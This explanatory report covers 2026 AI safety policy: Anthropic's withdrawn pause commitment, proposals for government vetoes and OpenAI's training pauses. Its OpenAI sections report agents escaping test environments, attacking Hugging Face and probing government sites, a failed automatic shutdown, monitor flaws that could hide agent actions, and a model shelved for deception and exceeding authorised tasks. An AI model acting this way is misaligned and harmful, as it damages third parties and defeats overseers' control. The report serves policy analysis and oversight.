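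Pausing alone may also cost less than the example assumes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is evidence against assuming that investors will always react badly to caution, though it does not show what a long halt to training would cost.

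### What the example does not justify

Given these numbers, Calder has a reason not to pause alone, but no good reason to refuse a conditional commitment. Suppose it promises to pause as soon as Dunmore does, with inspectors to confirm it. If Dunmore refuses, Calder continues and scores 0, as it would have without the promise. If Dunmore accepts, both score 8. The promise also gives Dunmore a reason to accept, because it can no longer hope to get ahead while Calder pauses.

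The inspectors might miss a secret training run. Let *p* be the chance that Dunmore cheats without anyone noticing. Calder's expected score is then 8(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 8 − 14*p*, which is above 0 as long as *p* is below about 57%. Calder could therefore gain from the agreement even if the inspections were quite unreliable.

The promise is less likely to take effect when it depends on more companies, because a single refusal could block it. Some rivals may not want a joint pause, perhaps because they think the danger is small or see a chance to catch up, and only a law could stop them. That is a reason to seek a law as well, but hardly a reason to withhold the promise, since a company gives up almost nothing if its conditional promise never takes effect.

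Anthropic made conditional commitments in its appendix. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, "we are committed to doing as well or better". These commitments fit the sequencing argument, but the argument would allow broader ones. The duty to delay covers only highly capable models. It depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself. The appendix contains no open offer to stop if particular rivals also agree to stop, although the head of one such rival had publicly described the same problem.

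Williams and Freund considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pause and fallen behind, kept it and used the old exception for careless rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred dropping it, because relying on the exception would have given the company an incentive to understate how much risk its models added. But Anthropic could also have turned the promise into a general offer to pause with others. This would have avoided the disadvantage of stopping alone and given rivals and lawmakers a definite proposal to accept.

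The sequencing argument also depends on the company pressing for rules that would bind its rivals. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument required, though they recognised the political difficulty. Karnofsky had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. The federal disclosure law that Anthropic had proposed would not have made any competitor pause. The company set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", rules that tighten as risks grow. Amodei did not call for stronger laws until later in 2026. Anthropic had therefore dropped its promise to pause alone in February, before it asked for a binding rule to replace it.

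### The charge of a broken promise

Much of the anger was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected earlier statements by Anthropic staff who had presented the pause as firm. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would stop, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

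Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from this impression. He said they had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments had more appetite for strict regulation. If he is right about regulation, the promise may have helped delay strict laws. Anthropic later gave the absence of such laws as a reason for withdrawing the promise.

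Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, gave the fullest reply. He said the company had hoped its voluntary commitments would make similar laws more likely by showing that the commitments worked. But he conceded that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also said that discussion of something like version 3.0 had been widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions with a firm pause rule, in March and May 2025. Mowshowitz reported that the board approved the change only shortly before its release, but outsiders relying on the rule in 2025 did not know that the company was considering removing it.

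Hubinger defended his earlier statement by saying it had described where the policy drew its lines and had not promised that they would never move. This is a fair reading, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics, partly because the policy also contained an exception that applied if rivals were careless. Even so, they thought Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and had failed to correct it.

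The withdrawal may make later agreements harder to reach. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. In the two-company example, Dunmore will not join if it estimates the chance that Calder will secretly keep working or abandon the deal at more than 57%. A company that dropped one promise to pause before it ever had to pause gives its rivals a reason to raise that estimate. An agreement with penalties and outside inspectors would depend less on reputation, which is another reason for a company in Anthropic's position to want one.

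Many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund also feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### Whether the old thresholds could have worked

Several critics agreed with Anthropic that the old policy was unworkable. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" given Anthropic's goals. He thought the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz preferred that Anthropic withdraw the policy openly rather than change it quietly just before releasing a dangerous model. Thomas said that precise rules written years in advance had distorted the company's priorities, incentives and thinking about risk.

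Anthropic's experience that month supports them. Its old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgments than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy but kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

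The same events also support a less generous reading, that the company removed a threshold just as its models were reaching it. Both readings could be true. A threshold that nobody can measure is a poor trigger for a halt, but Anthropic had already dealt with such uncertainty in 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out danger from biological weapons. It could have applied the same rule to pausing, and stopped whenever it could not make a good case that a model was safe. That would probably have led to long and expensive pauses, possibly for harmless models. The difficulty of measurement therefore explains why Anthropic needed new thresholds, but its decision to drop the pause rests mainly on the argument about competition.

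Chris Painter of METR thought Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk had not kept up with the models. He liked the emphasis on public reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

### Who judges the new thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix did not require a pause. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its role in outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

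Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice. Under the April wording, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

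Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at normal speed. This might have counted as a doubling in April, but it no longer did in July. Anthropic argued that a steady trend is a reason to expect the trend to continue, and that it wanted the threshold to mark the point where AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. That aim is sensible, but the threshold also determines when the appendix applies and when an outside review becomes compulsory, so Anthropic also changed its own obligations by redefining it.

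Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They suggested easy ways to bind the company more tightly, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of its risk assessments.

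In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, and kept the right to remove confidential details from the published review. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had used that right, and it could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decided whether its models had crossed the threshold.

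## June to September 2026: Calls for a government veto, and pauses the companies chose

In June 2026, four months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the US government keep dangerous models off the market, including Anthropic's. By the end of September, OpenAI had stopped training twice and shelved a new model, each time by its own decision.

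### Amodei's case for a veto over releases

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the most advanced models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. His proposal had four main parts:

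- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could "block or deter" the release of a model if those tests pointed to unacceptable risks. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
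- The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- Companies would have to protect their model weights, test their own defences regularly and report serious incidents promptly.

Anthropic had not asked for this much since 2023. In his August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He asked for them 22 months later, roughly in line with that timetable.

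He defended his earlier preference for transparency rules much as Anthropic had in 2024, arguing that a detailed law written before anyone knew what form the dangers would take might have missed the worst of them. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own policy, where a fixed list of requirements for future models could end up putting 95% of the effort into the ones that mattered little. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. Disclosure would meanwhile produce the evidence for a more precise law later.

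Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattack had alarmed banks and governments, now provided that evidence. By his earlier standard, though, part of the request was still premature. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. He wanted the veto to cover both immediately because Congress can take several years to act, and he thought even the early steps under way in Washington were at least a year behind the technology.

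The veto would have applied only to deployment. Amodei did not propose that anyone outside a company should be able to stop a training run or the internal use of a model. This is a large gap, because two of his four risks, loss of control and automated research, can cause harm before a release. American aviation law has no such gap, since a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it flies a prototype. Amodei thought that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need more aggressive powers, which he did not specify.

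He also left open whether a company would have to wait for a verdict before it launched. Suppose the tests of Calder's model run past its planned release date of 1 June. If Calder must wait, the proposal is close to licensing. If Calder may launch unless the government steps in, the proposal is a deployment block, though it would not necessarily need a judge.

### The accusation that strict rules would protect Anthropic

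Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios predicted accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The first accusation has some basis. Outside tests and strong security cost a newcomer with one large model nearly as much as they cost Anthropic, which has far more revenue to pay for them. But a computing-power threshold would exempt most start-ups. Anthropic had also built the model that caused the alarm, so the government might well have used the veto on Anthropic first.

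It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that Anthropic risked little by calling for a power that no government was about to take. Amodei tried to answer this by publishing a legislative proposal with the essay and promising "substantial financial backing" for it. The bill that Anthropic drafted in October is a better test of how much control the company was ready to give up.

Distrust of government also led Amodei to confine the proposed veto to named risks. He worried that AI would soon be too powerful to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wanted each to be able to check the other.

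### OpenAI's four halts

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its models four times between July and September. It made each decision itself.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What outsiders could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pause, from late July | Agents attacked Hugging Face and other services | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | METR investigated the attack; the account of the pause was OpenAI's own | OpenAI restarted work that met its new security rules |
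| Restrictions on Astra, from 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out a Critical ability for cyberattack | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | OpenAI planned tests by government agencies and safety groups | OpenAI released the model on 3 September |
| Second pause, announced on 25 September | An agent under test gained internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and use of the most capable models with tools | METR and Redwood had reviewed OpenAI's systems but not verified its fixes | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after its own checks |
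| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | The model fell short in OpenAI's alignment tests | A release planned for October | The tests were OpenAI's own | OpenAI released a later model in November |

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. Thousands of its agents had broken out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them had taken part in the attack, Kahn reported. The agents had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained in August that it first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This halt was broader than the training pause that followed. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the later stages.

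The restrictions on Astra came from a test result. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattack if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra. It treated the doubt as a reason for caution instead of waiting for proof.

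But OpenAI paused only the work that did not yet meet the stricter controls it announced with the finding. The framework requires a full halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the partial pause as a slowdown in development. OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, which is a sensible order if the purpose of a pause is to learn whether a model is safe. On 3 September, 27 days after the warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

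### The second pause and its failed shutdown

The escape on 20 September was the first that OpenAI had acknowledged since it tightened its security in August. An agent working on an information-search task got internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, but the escape suggested that the August repairs had not been enough.

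The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's ability to stop a run. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, although OpenAI's rule for the most serious alarms allowed only 30 minutes. A legal power to stop a model would be of little use without a working shutdown, because a government that ordered a halt would depend on the same staff and controls.

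ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running during the second pause, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to need to pause again as AI developed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted six days after OpenAI announced the pause, and that the company made the restart public more than three weeks later, on 23 October.

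### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could learn more about the escapes than about the pauses, because an escaped agent leaves traces on other people's systems. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about this. Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect on its site.

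Even affected organisations could learn of an incident late. TechSpot reported that Australia's government learned only in September that an agent had got around restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A paused training run leaves no such trace. In August OpenAI wrote only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but BNN Bloomberg reported that they had not verified this. The main public evidence that it was safe to resume was therefore OpenAI's own statements.

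The two pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop before its rivals do. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

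This is only weak evidence against the sequencing argument, which concerns long pauses that mainly protect other people. OpenAI's pauses were short, and the company had strong reasons of its own, including a Senate investigation, to repair systems that were attacking third parties. A company might pause for two weeks to fix a problem and still refuse to pause for a year while its rivals continued.

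### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

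OpenAI blocked this release because of how the model behaved. Its Preparedness Framework mostly sets capability thresholds, and a model can be untrustworthy without crossing any of them. The decision showed that OpenAI would delay a product for a reason those thresholds might not have covered.

The delay is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because customers were expecting the model and a competitor could have won them over in the meantime. But OpenAI had written the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself. Another company could have released a similar model, and OpenAI could have lowered its own standard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

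### OpenAI's appeals for a slowdown

On 6 September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI published its figures that day on how much research its agents were doing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a personal essay about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control.

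Meanwhile, OpenAI kept announcing stronger models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) pointed out that the company had released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's post. Two days after the post, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved a result that mathematicians had sought for decades. These announcements did not contradict Pachocki's post, since he objected to continuing at full speed for "much longer" and did not call for an immediate stop.

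Some staff at the rival laboratory, Anthropic, wanted action as well as statements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left on 8 September and said that neither company was "acting responsibly". Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. People who resign or publicly criticise their employer's plans are unlikely to be doing so as marketing, so their statements suggest that the fear inside the laboratories was real, whatever use executives made of it.

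Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose RAISE Act the industry had fought, wrote that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The charge is somewhat credible in OpenAI's case, because its president, Brockman, had helped fund the campaign against Bores.

The Trump administration rejected the appeals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Later that month Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot", Condon reported. The two reasons are in tension, since a country with a long lead can slow down a little and stay ahead. Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, so he did not oppose all coordination.

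### Amodei's three steps

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the request changed from a veto over releases to a slower rate of progress. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that it did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

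1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

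Two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also thought a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not see this as OpenAI's problem alone, because Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents. 千龙网 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

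Amodei still thought that the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 had made little sense. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026, models were misbehaving in ways that researchers could study. He thought that if slowing down gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, researchers could use the time to make a disaster much less likely.

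This is a good reason to expect more from a pause in 2026, at least for alignment research, but a weaker reason to dismiss one in 2023. Governments could have used the time to build testing bodies and write laws, and companies could have improved their security. Amodei argued in September that slowing down would give the public time to deliberate, which would have been equally true in 2023. He could reply that politicians would have wasted the time, since few of them took the danger seriously before they saw what the models could do.

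Amodei's steps are consistent with the sequencing argument Anthropic used in February. The company acted alone on access for evaluators, which puts it at little disadvantage in a race, but made a slowdown depend on others. He thought a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

Altman publicly backed the call to slow down so that safeguards could catch up. The heads of the two leading companies now agreed, but competition law restricts pacts between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman's endorsement had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. These restrictions give companies a legitimate reason to involve the government, but they do not prevent any one company from slowing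 down alone.

### Whether embedded evaluators can stop anything

Amodei gave embedded evaluators three jobs: checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether its models and training methods are safe. None of these includes the power to order a halt. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But those supervisors belong to public authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct, and an organisation like METR has no such authority over an AI company.

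Access still matters. An auditor who came to Calder once a year might discover only months after the launch, or never, that its staff had dropped the test result. An evaluator who worked alongside the staff could learn of it the same week and tell the board, or the public if the terms of access allowed it. Calder could still launch on 1 June, but it would be much harder for the company to claim that it had not known.

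Evaluators could also make a joint pause easier to agree on. In the example of the two companies, Calder's expected score from a joint pause was 8 − 14*p*, where *p* is the chance that Dunmore cheats without anyone noticing. If evaluators inside Dunmore cut *p* from 50% to 10%, Calder's score rises from 1 to 6.6. Evaluators inside Calder would reassure Dunmore in the same way, but they would not help Calder find out whether Dunmore was cheating. By admitting evaluators on its own, Anthropic could therefore repair some of the trust it lost in February, but to find out what its rivals were doing, it needed them to admit evaluators too, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

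The June and September proposals would be stronger together, because an evaluator could pass a finding to a government with the power to block a release. But even combined, they would give nobody outside the company the power to stop a training run if the evaluator saw the model behaving dangerously halfway through.

METR's work on Anthropic's August Risk Report shows that an outsider can check a company's risk assessment without holding a veto. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. It gave less weight to Anthropic's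 safeguards and alignment training.

METR was much harsher about the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned from METR that the omitted material mattered, but not what it contained. Anthropic remained free to keep its models in use and to train the next ones.

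Amodei's June essay gives two different standards for the veto he wanted, so a government with that power might not have known how to act on such a review. In one passage, the government should block a model that does "not meet high standards of safety", so the company has to show that its model is safe. In another, it may block a model that an assessment finds "to present unacceptable risks", so the government has to show that the model is dangerous. METR's criticism of the evidence could have justified a block under the first standard, but its best guess that the risk was low would probably have let the model through under the second.

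## September and October 2026: The White House accord, bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

On 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to check their models more thoroughly but kept control over whether to halt them. A bill in the House of Representatives would have let the government block a release. Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft, which would have let only a federal judge block a release, and only in narrow circumstances.

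### The accord's four layers

Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The other signatories were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the usual term. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

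1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

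The accord covers release and also training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped. But each layer leads only to a report or a fix. None sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and no outsider can order a halt. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger in this respect because companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

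OpenAI restarted training two days after Brockman signed. METR and Redwood had not verified its repairs, and none of the four layers required OpenAI to wait until they had.

The accord could still improve how companies decide whether to halt. In 2025, OpenAI's and Meta's safety frameworks did not provide for internal audits of AI risk management. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find such warnings harder to ignore if independent directors received them too. This would help less at Meta, where Zuckerberg can replace the directors.

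The accord sets no penalties, and nobody is charged with enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the work as finished, Basu reported.

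If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could weaken the case for a law, because the administration can point to the companies' promises instead. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, supported those promises by signing. But if he had refused, his competitors would have written the safety standards without him, since the signatories agreed to develop them at regular meetings.

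### The FRONTIER Act and its price

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed stronger rules in June. Their discussion draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

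The June draft would require large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If Calder, the invented company, broke one rule for 90 days, it could owe $90 million, while California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

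The draft put a Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of oversight, with $300 million over three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already worked with the center voluntarily.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block the deployment of risky models, according to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would take the final decision on a release away from the company. But the power to block deployment would not by itself let the government stop a training run.

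In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Obernolte–Trahan proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill was still before Congress in October.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. In October, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl that Newsquawk (2026) relayed. This suggests that one company's objections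 could delay a bill negotiated by the Senate's majority leader. The headline did not say what the disagreements were about, so it is not evidence that Anthropic wanted a weaker law.

OpenAI's side was active in the states as well as in Washington. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's top strategist called the state-by-state route to AI law "reverse federalism", while the super PAC that Brockman helped fund was trying to preempt state laws. As Stan's title suggests, a dispute over whether states or Congress should write the rules can distract from whether those rules would let anyone stop a model.

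Florida's attorney general has tried to shift the decision to halt from OpenAI to a court without a new law, by asking the court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Such an order would cover development, which the FRONTIER Act's power over deployment does not. It would bind only OpenAI, so competitors could keep developing new models.

### Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration

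Before Anthropic took a draft to Congress, it had clashed twice with the administration that would have enforced the draft. The first dispute was over military use of Claude. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official said the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government.

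On 26 March, a federal judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the ban while the case continues, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). In her ruling, she described the administration's conduct as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, Tech Jacks Solutions reported. The ban kept Claude out of government agencies, and the designation barred defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but neither took it off the market.

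The second clash did take models off the market. On 10 June, Amodei published his essay asking for a government veto. Two days later, Anthropic shut off its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. It cut off all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

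A jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, triggered the order. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the order to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that the government lifted the controls by mid-July, after Anthropic added safeguards.

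An outside authority had therefore blocked a leading company from deploying its models, though no law had been written for that purpose. Politico described a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives. Amodei still said the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology, but he called this concern vague and thought it came from a misunderstanding, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

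His two positions are consistent, because he had asked for a veto with published tests and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the June order had neither. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) recorded that even two policy analysts who did not share Anthropic's views on regulation objected to the escalation. But the officials' concern about the jailbreak may have had some merit, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before they lifted the order.

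### The procedure in Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson confirmed it was genuine and said it represented the Advanced AI Framework, the proposal Anthropic had published in June. The spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

A court could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these thresholds mirrored California's laws.

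The summaries by Bot Mutiny and Hashim describe the procedure:

1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and periodically assesses the developer and its models. Evaluators certify themselves, and the developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
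3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it must petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Judges often give weight to an agency's technical findings, but this one would have to decide independently whether the model was dangerous.
5. The judge must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, to users and to the public. If Commerce makes its case, the judge can suspend the model.

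Under the draft, no other federal department, agency or officer could have suspended a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would also have displaced state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. It would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

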